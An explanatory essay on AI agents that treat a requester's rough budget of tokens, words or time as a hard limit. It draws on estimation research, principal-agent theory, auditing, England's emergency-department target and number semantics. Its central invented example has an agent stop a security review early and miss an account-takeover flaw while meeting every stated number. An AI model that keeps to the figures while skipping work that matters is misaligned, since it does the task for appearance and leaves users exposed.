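# When AI agents obey a budget estimate and fail the task

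## What a resource guess is

A resource guess is a person's estimate, given when they hand over a task, of how much time, length, computing or money it will need. Exceeding the estimate does no harm beyond the extra resources used. People give these estimates to colleagues and contractors, and increasingly to AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out a task over many steps using tools, often without a person approving each step. An agent can keep to the estimate exactly and still deliver work that doesn't serve the requester's purpose.

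The owner of a small online shop might ask an AI agent to review the shop's code repository for security problems, in about 800 words, by five o'clock, and within 30,000 tokens. (Tokens are the units in which a language model's provider counts and bills text.) The purpose of the review, meaning what the owner wants the finished work to achieve, is to find out whether the shop is safe to open to customers tomorrow.

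At 4:40 the agent submits a 790-word report, having used 28,600 tokens. It has checked the shop's third-party packages against a list of known flaws, searched the code for a few risky commands, and reported two outdated packages and an error page that shows too much. All of this is accurate, but the agent has missed the serious flaw. When a customer resets a password, one file checks that the reset code is genuine and another changes the password, but neither checks that the code belongs to that customer's account. Anyone with an account can therefore take over anyone else's. The agent read the first file but stopped before the second, because reading it would have pushed the total past 30,000 tokens.

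The shop is invented, but real flaws that span several files are also hard to find. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight leading models on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. They caught about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in a single file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more.

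Some of those reviews would have failed even with a bigger allowance. The runs had no token limit, only a one-hour timeout, and in 68% of the misses the agent had reported on the right file but argued for the wrong mechanism. With Claude Opus 5.5, Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in token use between hits and misses on targets of similar difficulty. The shop review is a narrower case because the next step was clear and only the budget estimate kept the agent from taking it.

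### Agents, harnesses and tokens

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. The model takes in information, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs it in a loop and applies limits. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, while *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, treats the two words as synonyms. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the harness most broadly of the three, including the operational configuration as well as the software. The broad sense is the useful one here, because the harness can contain a limit that the model has no information about.

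A token is often only part of a word. Anthropic has estimated that a Claude token is roughly 3.5 English characters, so an 800-word report takes about 1,400 tokens, less than a twentieth of the 30,000 in the request. Nearly all the rest are used for reading code, running tools and reasoning. An agent that saves tokens therefore does so mostly by investigating less, and the report is still full length.

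Even a budget of "30,000 tokens" can be counted in more than one way. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Task budgets*, describes a short security audit of a repository. Anthropic counts each new piece of text towards the budget once, which puts the audit at 19,000 tokens. But the developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, so the same audit sends about 20,800 tokens to the model and gets 15,000 back, nearly 36,000 in all. The audit therefore fits within a 30,000-token limit only on the first count. A requester who types the number into a chat box has probably never considered which count they mean.

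A model's context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can consider at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to working memory. The window's size depends on the model, and nothing the requester writes changes it.

An optimiser is any process that looks for the option scoring highest on some measure. Training is strictly an optimiser, since it adjusts a model towards higher scores. A running agent is only roughly one, to the extent that it picks the steps that best satisfy the request as it has interpreted it. If it has interpreted the request as three numbers, with nothing about customers arriving tomorrow, the 790-word review scores very well.

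### Four things a number can be

A hard limit is one that a system or a third party enforces by cutting off or rejecting any work beyond it. For example, Anthropic's API stops a model's response when it reaches the limit set by max_tokens.

A soft budget is a stated allowance that the worker may exceed with some penalty. Anthropic also offers one, called a "task budget". The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to pace itself. Anthropic describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing.

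A resource guess is the mildest kind of soft budget, because the only consequence of exceeding it is using more of the resource. "About 800 words" in the security review is a resource guess if the shop owner was picturing a page and a half but would happily read two.

A value commitment is a constraint the requester wants kept because of what it protects, such as safety, privacy or a promise to someone. An example is "Do not open the customer records." A value commitment doesn't need to include a number, and it still applies if the agent finds an extra flaw.

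Whether a limit is enforced doesn't show how important it is. A hard limit may protect nothing that anyone cares about, such as a default that an engineer set last year and forgot, while a value commitment may have no software enforcing it. An operator can also tell an agent about a limit (disclosure) without stopping the agent when it gets there (enforcement), or do the reverse. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents under four conditions: a cap that was enforced but not mentioned in the prompt, a cap that was stated in the prompt but not enforced, a cap that was both stated and enforced, and no cap except a high safety ceiling.

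The wording of a request rarely shows which of the four is meant, so an agent has to infer it from the circumstances. For example, "500 words" is a hard limit if a journal's submission form rejects anything longer. It is a soft budget if it comes from a manager who reads on a phone between meetings and would be slightly annoyed by 560. A colleague who says it over coffee may only mean a page rather than a chapter, which makes it a resource guess. If an election office has promised every candidate 500 words in the same leaflet, the number is a value commitment, because giving one candidate forty more would be unfair to the rest.

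Literal compliance means staying within the stated number regardless of how this affects the result. In the security review, it leads to an early stop, where the agent ends the work before it serves its purpose even though it could continue. An overrun is any use of a resource beyond the stated number. Reading the second password file would have been an overrun, and so would adding a hundred words of padding.

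### Estimates, targets and commitments

Software managers faced the same confusion long before they used AI agents. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, defines an estimate as a prediction of how long a project will take or how much it will cost. A target is a statement of a desirable business objective, such as having a version ready to show at a May trade show, or limiting a release to $2 million because no more money is available. A commitment is a promise to deliver agreed functions, at an agreed level of quality, by an agreed date. The three can share the same figure and still differ, since needing a release by May is not evidence that anyone can build it by then.

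McConnell complains that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan to hit a target. Tips from the same book, listed in O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, include asking whether a single-figure estimate is really a target and how probable the figure is, since the probability is never 100%. McConnell told the software engineering podcast SE Radio that distinguishing these terms stops people from making commitments when they think they are only estimating.

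A resource guess is an estimate in McConnell's sense, but the roles are reversed. In a software office, the worker makes the estimate and the boss turns it into a commitment, whereas with an agent the requester makes the estimate, usually knowing less about the job than the agent soon will, and the agent treats it as a commitment. The agent also commits to only part of what McConnell's term covers. His commitment includes functionality and quality as well as the date, but the shop's review met the date, length and token count and fell short on quality.

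### Why the guesses are often wrong

An agent that obeys people's estimates can do damage because those estimates are often poor and tend to be too low. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this tendency the planning fallacy. They noted that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

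Kahneman and Tversky blamed what they called an internal approach to prediction, in which the forecaster thinks through the parts of the job at hand and neglects how similar jobs turned out. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps that each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Adding a margin for slippage seldom corrects the error, because the margin is too small. Their remedy was an external approach, which starts from how long such projects usually take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) later described as central to the fallacy that people are optimistic about the task in front of them even though they are fairly pessimistic about their predictions in general.

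Most requesters have no record of how many tokens similar jobs used, and token use varies widely even when the same job is repeated. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Runs of the same problem differed by up to thirty times in total tokens. On average, the run that used the most tokens out of a model's four attempts at a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, so a budget set at the lower figure would cover only about half of the higher one. The spread between problems was wider, with the problem that used the most tokens taking about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

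A job's apparent difficulty is also a poor guide to how many tokens it will use. Professional developers had rated these problems by how long a person would need to solve them, and the ratings were only weakly related to token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

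Much of the variation between runs comes from rereading. The harness sends the accumulated conversation back to the model at every step, so anything the agent reads early counts as input again on every later call. If the agent opens a 5,000-token file with 40 calls still to come, the file adds 200,000 input tokens to the run. Two runs that differ in a single early choice can therefore use very different numbers of tokens.

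Asking the agent to estimate its own resource use helps only a little. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and run the existing tests, then asked it to predict its token use instead of fixing the problem. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the job itself. Nabi and colleagues compare these underestimates to the planning fallacy, though the two may share only the direction of the error.

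Those models are now at least a generation old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, collected 11,712 runs from six models, including GPT-5.4, and again found that token use on a single task could vary by more than a factor of ten. They built a program to forecast it. Before a run began, the program did slightly worse on average than the best existing method. Once it had data from the run in progress, its error was 27.8% smaller than that of the best competing method. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, its typical error at the start was 144,000 tokens, almost five times the shop owner's allowance.

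So the shop owner's 30,000 is a guess about a quantity that specialised software cannot predict precisely. It may also be the wrong order of magnitude. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured agents that searched real projects for a vulnerability and built an input to trigger it. The agents averaged from about 1 million to 14.5 million tokens per task, depending on the agent and its tools. That work is heavier than writing a review, and the totals include reread text, but 30,000 still looks like a figure that someone chose because it sounded like plenty.

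### Would the requester have wanted it spent?

A wrong guess does not by itself justify an overrun. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on a given problem tended to peak at a moderate cost and then level off, and that in the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. So the test has to be whether the requester would have wanted the extra resource spent if they had known what it would achieve.

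The owner would surely accept an overrun to examine the second password file, because a few thousand more tokens would have shown whether strangers could take over customers' accounts. The owner wouldn't accept a hundred extra words restating the outdated packages, even though that overrun is far smaller. Where a value commitment is at stake, an overrun is normally unacceptable whatever the extra resources would achieve.

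Larger sums make the test harder to apply. Yang and colleagues also tried two harnesses designed for security work. One from Anthropic found 7.7 percentage points more of the flaws than the same model did in an ordinary coding harness, at about ten times the median cost. The ordinary scans with that model averaged 44 cents, so a bank would presumably accept the increase, but a hobbyist checking every small change might not. No requester would have paid for OpenAI's security harness if told the results in advance. It cost about five times as much as the ordinary one on average and found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws, largely because it more often reported nothing.

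The agent has to judge before the budget runs out, so it could only tell the requester what it expects further work to achieve. In the shop's case, it could say that one file on the password path is still unread and that reading it will take the total somewhat over 30,000. An agent that has just opened the same six files for the fourth time has no comparable prospect to report.

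## Why an optimiser stops at the stated number

Whether the requester would have wanted more of a resource spent is a question of value against cost, and it takes one line to write down. Let x be the amount of the resource that the agent uses, V(x) the value to the requester of the work it can do with that amount, and c the price of each unit. The requester's real objective is to

maximise V(x) − c·x.

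The request as typed, with its budget B, amounts to something else:

maximise V(x), subject to x ≤ B.

The typed version replaces the price c with B. If the requester thought about B at all, they chose it by guessing which x would give the best balance. If the guess is exactly right, and more work would always improve the result a little, the two versions have the same answer. If the guess is wrong, an agent can solve the typed version perfectly and still leave the requester worse off.

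Economists call the gain from loosening a limit by one unit its shadow price. In the typed problem, the shadow price is the rate at which the work is still improving when the agent reaches B. If that rate is above the requester's c, the budget is too tight, and if it is below c, the budget is too loose. But the typed problem doesn't include c, so an agent that takes it literally can't make this comparison. For the requester, c is the same on both sides of B, but the typed objective subtracts nothing for units below B and rules out every unit above it, however much that unit would improve the work.

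### The security review in numbers

Suppose a perfect review of the code is worth 100 points to the shop's owner, and a review that uses x thousand tokens is worth V(x) = 100(1 − e^(−x/50)). The figures are invented, but the curve's shape is plausible for work that starts with the most obvious checks. The first ten thousand tokens add 18 points, while the ten thousand after the first hundred thousand add about 2.5. Suppose also that a thousand tokens cost the owner the equivalent of half a point, so c = 0.5.

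The agent should continue until the value added by another thousand tokens falls to the 0.5 points deducted for using them. After x thousand tokens, the review's value is rising by 2e^(−x/50) points per thousand, and setting that equal to 0.5 gives x = 50 ln 4, or 69.3. The review is then worth 75 points, and deducting 34.7 for the tokens used leaves a net value of 40.3.

| Tokens used (thousands) | Value | Cost | Net value | Rate of further gain per thousand |
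|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the owner's guess) | 45.1 | 15.0 | 30.1 | 1.10 |
| 69.3 (the best amount) | 75.0 | 34.7 | 40.3 | 0.50 |
| 120 (an overgenerous guess) | 90.9 | 60.0 | 30.9 | 0.18 |

With a budget of 30, the literal agent stops while further reading would still add about 1.10 points per thousand tokens and subtract 0.50 for the tokens used, so the owner loses a quarter of the available net value. With a budget of 120, the same agent uses the whole budget, because the review is still improving slightly and the problem as typed subtracts nothing for tokens within that limit. The owner loses about as much as with the budget of 30.

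Larger errors do more damage. A guess of a tenth of the best amount leaves a net value of 9.5. A guess of ten times the best amount would lose the owner about 247 points if the agent used it all, which is a good reason to give some number. A real agent would probably stop before that, since extra tokens can bring no further benefit, as happened in Bai and colleagues' coding runs.

An agent can stop at exactly 30,000 tokens without treating the budget as an absolute ban on going further. Suppose it counts the 0.50 that each thousand tokens cost and also expects a penalty for each thousand over budget. If the penalty is 0.30, the agent continues to about 46,000 tokens. If the penalty is 0.60, the cost and penalty add up to 1.10, which is what reading another thousand tokens would gain at that point, so the agent stops at 30,000. Any larger penalty has the same effect. Jobs that would otherwise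 have ended at many different points can therefore all end at the same round number, and a cluster of finishing times or lengths at that number is a sign that someone is penalising work beyond it.

On the smooth curve, a review cut short at 30 thousand tokens keeps nearly half of its possible value. Much work doesn't follow that curve. Suppose tracing the password flaw through both files is worth 100 points when complete and nothing before then, and needs 36 thousand tokens. An agent that stops at 30 thousand costs the owner 15 points and delivers nothing of value, for a net value of −15. Finishing costs 3 more points and gives a net value of 82.

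The shadow price is misleading here because it measures only the value of the next unit. At 30 thousand tokens, one thousand more would add nothing, so an agent that compared the next thousand with its cost would also stop. It should instead compare the value of finishing the job with the cost of all the remaining tokens, ignoring the 15 points already spent, which it can't recover. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the remaining six thousand tokens have better than a 3% chance of completing the job. If an agent knew from the start that the job needed 36 thousand tokens and that it would stop at 30 thousand regardless, it would serve the owner better by not starting.

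### Where the cuts fall

So far x has been a single quantity, but the shop owner gave three numbers and left a further dimension of the work, thoroughness, without one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard economic model of this situation, in which a worker divides limited attention among several tasks and the employer can measure some of them much better than others.

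In one example, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor who remodels a house. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things the homeowner can't measure, such as care over details and helpful advice. The contractor minds only the total amount of attention, so giving more to one means giving less to the other. The homeowner pays a fixed sum and may add a bonus that grows with punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that a job done with no care is worthless, however promptly the contractor finishes.

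If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor focuses entirely on being punctual, since nothing else earns extra pay, and the homeowner gets a worthless job on time. Without a bonus, the contractor has no reason to favour either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and that the contractor will divide that work however the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore doesn't reward punctuality, even though the homeowner values it and can measure it.

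Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why contracts for home remodelling seldom include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check its quality, which makes rewarding speed less dangerous. They acknowledged that the difference might also arise because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel any clause about completion dates. They suggested their theory could also help explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage.

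In the shop's case, anyone can confirm in a few seconds that the report kept to all three numbers. To confirm that it was thorough, the owner would have to pay someone to redo much of the review. An agent that is trying to look good on whatever the owner can check will therefore read less. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is weaker where attention to one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then helps both. That is unlikely with a token budget, since every file the agent reads counts against the budget.

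Unlike the contractor, a language model earns no wage, so nothing in a single run corresponds exactly to the bonus. The closer match is in training, where developers may include length or token use in the formula that scores a model's answers.

### Auditors and their hours

Auditing nearly meets the conditions of the multitask model. An auditor checks a company's accounts by working through a programme of required steps, and the audit firm budgets the hours. Counting hours is easy, but *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) explains that judging the quality of an audit is hard even for the firm's own partners, who rely on what their staff have marked as done. The shortcut that researchers have studied most is premature sign-off, in which an auditor marks a required step as complete without finishing it or noting the omission.

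Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that shortcuts and misreporting increased sharply as auditors came to see their time budgets as almost unattainable. Of the audit seniors they surveyed in Ireland, 36% admitted that they at least sometimes reduced the quality of their work to meet a tight budget, and 54% at least sometimes worked in their own time without recording it (results reprinted by Pierce and Sweeney).

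Pierce and Sweeney repeated many of the questions in 1999 with 130 second- and third-year trainees at four of the five largest firms in Ireland. Only 19% now said they cut quality in response to tight budgets. But when Pierce and Sweeney asked about premature sign-off without mentioning budgets, 24% admitted to it at least sometimes, and only 28% said they had never done it, compared with 40% in the earlier survey. Auditors evidently also skip steps for reasons other than tight budgets.

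The trainees' most common shortcuts were hard for a reviewer to see. At least sometimes, 43% accepted weak explanations from the client, 43% read documents only superficially, and 36% picked samples that avoided troublesome items. Only 10% let the paperwork in the file fall below their firm's acceptable standard. The multitask model predicts roughly this pattern, because a manager will look at the file.

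Another comparison fits the model less well. Alderman and Deitrick's 1982 survey of 274 American auditors suggested that premature sign-off was more likely in parts of the audit that required less documentation. Pierce and Sweeney looked for the same pattern in Ireland and found no significant relationship across the parts of an audit. Trainees thought premature sign-off happened most in the testing of a company's internal controls, which was also the part with the most documentation. Within each part, trainees who saw more documentation tended to report less premature sign-off, but the relationship was significant in only two of the ten parts.

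Auditors who admit to having skipped a step also may not skip one every time the hours run out. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, concluded from questionnaires at the largest firms that the practice was "not uncommon" but apparently not frequent. Bernardi and Arnold, in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, asked about a situation very like the shop agent's. They gave 494 auditors in 40 American offices a story about a colleague checking a client's inventory. The colleague has used nearly all the budgeted hours, sees that the job needs more, asks a supervisor for an extension and is refused. The auditors divided 100 points among four things the colleague might do, according to how likely they thought each was.

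Out of 100 points, stopping at the budget and signing off received only 6.8 on average, while finishing the work and reporting all the extra hours received 32.8. The remaining 60 or so went to finishing the work and hiding some or all of the overrun. The results did not differ significantly between audits slightly over their overall budget and those well over it.

These are predictions about a colleague. Bernardi and Arnold asked for them because people are more candid about others than about themselves. If the predictions are roughly right, most auditors do the audit properly and falsify their hours to appear within budget. Penalties may be part of the reason. In *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe*, Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002) tabulate an earlier survey of 150 staff accountants by the punishment that firms imposed. About 63% had under-reported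 their hours, which carried no penalty, but 21% had signed off a step prematurely, for which they could lose their jobs.

If the harness counts every token, an agent can't finish a job with unrecorded work, as a person can by using a free evening. It can only stop, ask for more budget or openly exceed the limit, and asking doesn't help when no one is there to answer. The 6.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would stop early, and is quite possibly far too low.

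In *Time out*, Hawkins, Newman and colleagues (2024) studied a pilot at a large regional firm in which auditors had no time budgets and didn't record billable hours. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the auditors worked about as many hours as before, finished just as promptly and felt freer to gather additional evidence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed-wage contractor would behave the same way. This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one firm and a survey of 21 auditors.

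### England's four-hour target

Emergency departments in England have worked to a much more public target. Locker and Mason's *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* quotes the government's original promise that by 2004 no one would wait more than four hours between arriving and being admitted, transferred or discharged. The government then allowed for clinical exceptions, and from January 2005 the target applied to 98% of patients. In 2010 the government lowered the share to 95%.

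The target is a soft budget with a heavy penalty. According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), a hospital that missed the 95% mark in a given week of 2011/12 paid a $300 fine for each patient who had stayed too long, more than twice what it received on average for treating one. Some managers lost their jobs over poor results. Hospitals installed computer systems that tracked each patient's time and alerted doctors at three hours, for instance by changing the colour of the screen.

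At 15 English hospital trusts, the share of patients who left in the last 20 minutes before the four-hour limit rose from 4.7% in 2003 to 8.4% in 2006. Among elderly patients, it rose from 7.4% to 17.3%. The share of all patients dealt with within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%, yet the average stay, after adjustment, became 8.6 minutes longer. Many other things changed in those years, so the target may not have caused the increase in departures just before the limit, but the increase is what one would expect if extra minutes below the limit carried no penalty.

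Hospitals hit the number, but that doesn't show whether patients were better off. To find out, Gruber and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without the target, but they had no systematic national data from before it and no exempt hospitals for comparison. They fitted a smooth curve to the lengths of stay that they assumed the target hadn't affected, those under three hours or well over four, and extended it across the range in between. They used the difference between the curve and the actual pile-up of departures to calculate how many patients left earlier because of the target. They then used the same approach to compare treatment, costs and deaths.

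Gruber and colleagues estimated that the four-hour target shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests and admitted about 12% more of these patients to a hospital ward. The extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or in days on the ward. They concluded that many of these admissions were placeholders, since admitting a patient stops the four-hour clock whether or not the patient needs a bed. Even so, the government's payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

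Doctors evidently also shifted their attention from new arrivals to patients who were about to count as failures. New patients whom Gruber and colleagues expected to stay three to four hours waited particularly long when many others in the department were close to the limit.

Despite all this, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients whose stays the target affected, and after a year the reduction was still about 3%. Even if the benefit lasted only that one year, the target cost about $43,000 for each year of life it saved, well below the $100,000 that Gruber and colleagues give as a typical American valuation. They reported the 21 minutes and the 14% again when they published the study in a journal in 2023.

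The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved these lives. Gruber and colleagues separated the two by comparing groups of patients. People with more serious diagnoses had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger increase in admissions, and their death rates fell the most. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced waits and deaths by about as much as at other times. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits were responsible, although they don't establish cause, according to a VoxEU article about the study.

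The mortality result assumes that doctors didn't choose which patients to hurry based on their chances of survival, an assumption Gruber and colleagues could only partly test. The hurried patients were about as old as the others and about as likely to have come by ambulance. Their earlier medical records were slightly worse, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. The estimate of time saved is less secure. If hospitals hurried some patients by delaying others who would have left within three hours, the method would miss those delays and overstate the time saved.

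HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived.

A binding limit can therefore serve its purpose even when people meet it partly by gaming the count. This one could because waiting itself harmed patients, and hospitals had too little reason to prevent it. Gruber and colleagues note that emergency departments were not paid directly for being quicker, and that doctors might not fully consider how much a delay harms a patient. The fines gave hospitals a financial reason to shorten waits. Doctors also still cared whether their patients lived, so they saw a person with a knife wound first, regardless of the time limit.

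The shop owner's 30,000 tokens differ from the hospital's case because the owner already pays for each token and no one is harmed if the agent uses 36,000. The five o'clock deadline would be closer to the hospital's case if someone were already breaking into customers' accounts, since every extra minute of review would leave those accounts exposed for longer.

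## How to tell a guess from a limit that must be kept

The shop owner might have set the five o'clock deadline to protect customers from a thief, or might only hope to go home then. The agent has to act without knowing which, but it can treat the deadline as evidence of what the owner wants and weigh it alongside the wording of the request and what it knows about the job.

### How people read numbers

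A driver who sees a sign for a stop in 100 metres doesn't expect it at exactly that distance, but "103 metres" would suggest that somebody measured. The linguist Krifka describes a general principle that people tend to interpret round number words used for measuring as approximate. *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings* (Cummins, 2019) gives the example of "100 people attended", which can count as true when 98 or 102 came. According to Cummins, Krifka's explanation is that people may prefer approximate readings because these are mentally simpler.

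Lasersohn's *Pragmatic Halos* starts from the observation that people often say things that are untrue but close enough to the truth for practical purposes. Words such as "exactly" and "perfectly" signal how close the speaker means to be. Lauer's *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives an example with a time limit. Someone who knows that Mary arrived at 3:02 can often say "Mary was here by three" without doing anything wrong. They presumably couldn't if Mary had a three o'clock train to catch. In the theory presented in *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019), how loosely a statement can be read depends on the question that the speakers are trying to answer.

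*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), drawing on Krifka and Lasersohn, notes that people also use round numbers to signal less commitment when they are unsure of the exact value. Reporting 52 as 50 is usually acceptable, but reporting 50 as 52 can seem misleading. Adding "around" makes a round number even less exact. In the model in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), it conveys that nearby values are more likely than remote ones. Read that way, "about 800 words" favours 860 over 1,600 and sets no strict cutoff at 800.

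Most of this work concerns statements of fact, whereas a budget is an instruction. People also choose round numbers for real limits, such as the 500-word limit on the journal's submission form. So the roundness of 30,000 is good evidence that the owner didn't calculate it, but much weaker evidence that exceeding it is harmless. A budget of 32,768 tokens would look more like a software setting, because it is a power of two.

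### Whether language models read them the same way

In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro short scenes in which someone tells a friend what they paid for a kettle, a watch or a laptop. The models rated how likely various true prices were, and the researchers compared these ratings with people's ratings from an earlier experiment. People slightly favoured exact readings of sharp numbers such as $51. The models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, favouring exact readings of round numbers.

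The models knew roughly what such items usually cost. Their price estimates correlated with people's at about 0.9, but their interpretations of what the speaker meant correlated at only 0.37 to 0.53. Adding a worked example of how to reason through the speaker's likely aims and the usual prices raised these correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60, although Claude, which had started highest, barely improved.

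Those models are old, but newer ones can also be very literal. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychology experiments, including the number-word test. In one scene, a friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and Fred answers that it cost $51. People gave only about a 19% chance that the price was exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices up to about $1,000, presumably because hardly any new laptop costs $51. Gemini put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 averaged about 80%. Claude Opus put at least 90% on $51 in half of its ten runs and rated every price as equally likely in the other half.

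In this scene, people let their knowledge of laptops outweigh a stated figure. An agent that did the same with a 30,000-token budget, for a kind of job that usually takes far more, would suspect that the owner had misjudged the job. The scene isn't typical, because Wu and colleagues picked it for its severe mismatch. It also doesn't show how these models would read "30,000", since $51 isn't a round number.

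Models do notice when precision matters. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compared three models with 371 people who rated speakers giving a precise or an approximate number. In one scenario, the speaker says that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", either to an insurance agent or to a friend who is casually thinking of buying one. Approximate numbers lowered the speaker's ratings more when the situation called for precision. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects found in the experiment, but were less accurate about their size, and Gemini often exaggerated the effect of context by a factor of two or three. When Mühlenbernd told the models to consider what the speaker might know and why they might be speaking, the errors shrank for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-4o-mini.

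An agent that reads budgets this way would know that an insurer's number is stricter than a friend's, but could badly misjudge how much stricter. These experiments are only indirect evidence about budgets, though, because they tested how models read statements and the people making them, and a model might treat an instruction differently.

### Only the situations the author had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical version of this kind of reading. In its main example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her formula has no penalty for it, and a robot that only maximises its score drives into the lava.

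Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the formula as an observation about what Alice wants, rather than as the definition of it. They assume that Alice tends to write formulas that would produce good behaviour in the environment she is designing for. If w is her true goal, r the formula she writes and M the environment she has in mind, then

P(r | w, M) ∝ exp(β·V).

Here V is how well a robot following r would do in M, as judged by w. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing formulas. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal, given the formula Alice wrote.

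Alice's environment had no lava, so she could have written the same formula whether or not she minded lava. The formula therefore gives the robot no reason to favour either possibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language, with Alice as the speaker.

The shop owner's budget can be read in the same way. Suppose the owner pictured a review that would take about 20,000 tokens. In such a review, an agent that must stop at 30,000 behaves exactly like one that may continue if it needs to, so the number is no evidence of what the owner would want if the agent reached 30,000 with a crucial file unread. An instruction to "stop at 30,000 even if some files are left" would be strong evidence, because the owner would clearly have pictured that situation.

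The method assumes that the robot knows which environment Alice was designing for, but an agent given a typed request has to guess what situation the requester had in mind. The simulated robot also plans to avoid risk, so it goes around the lava. An agent at its budget may have no such safe option, because continuing could breach a real limit and stopping could leave the shop open to thieves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that an uncertain robot could ask for help, and this is often the closest alternative for an agent that has reached its budget.

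### Stop, continue or ask

Let p be the probability that the limit is hard, for example because the harness discards any report that isn't finished within 30,000 tokens. Suppose the owner loses 100 points if the agent breaches a hard limit, and 20 if it stops when the limit was only a guess. These figures are invented, and they leave out the small cost of the extra tokens. The expected loss is 100p from continuing and 20(1 − p) from stopping. These are equal when p is 1/6, so the agent should stop if p is higher and continue if it is lower.

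The agent may also be able to ask whether the budget is a guess or a limit. If it loses 2 points for asking but gets a reliable answer, it can do the right thing in either case.

| Chance that the limit is hard | Cost of continuing | Cost of stopping | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 19.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 1 | 2 |

Asking loses the fewest points when p is between 0.02 and 0.9. Outside that range, the agent is sure enough to act without interrupting the owner. If the owner is asleep, waiting for an answer might lose far more than 2 points. At p = 0.3, asking is worthwhile only if it loses fewer than 14 points, and at p = 0.1, fewer than 10. The agent also needs a way to ask, which a few experiments have provided by letting agents request a larger budget.

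The wording of the request can change the decision. Suppose the agent starts with a probability p = 0.3 that the number is a hard limit, and thinks people are four times as likely to write "about" before a guess as before a hard limit. If the owner wrote "about 30,000 tokens", the odds of a hard limit fall from 3:7 to 3:28, and p drops to just under 0.1. An agent that can't ask should then continue, though it should have stopped if the owner hadn't written "about".

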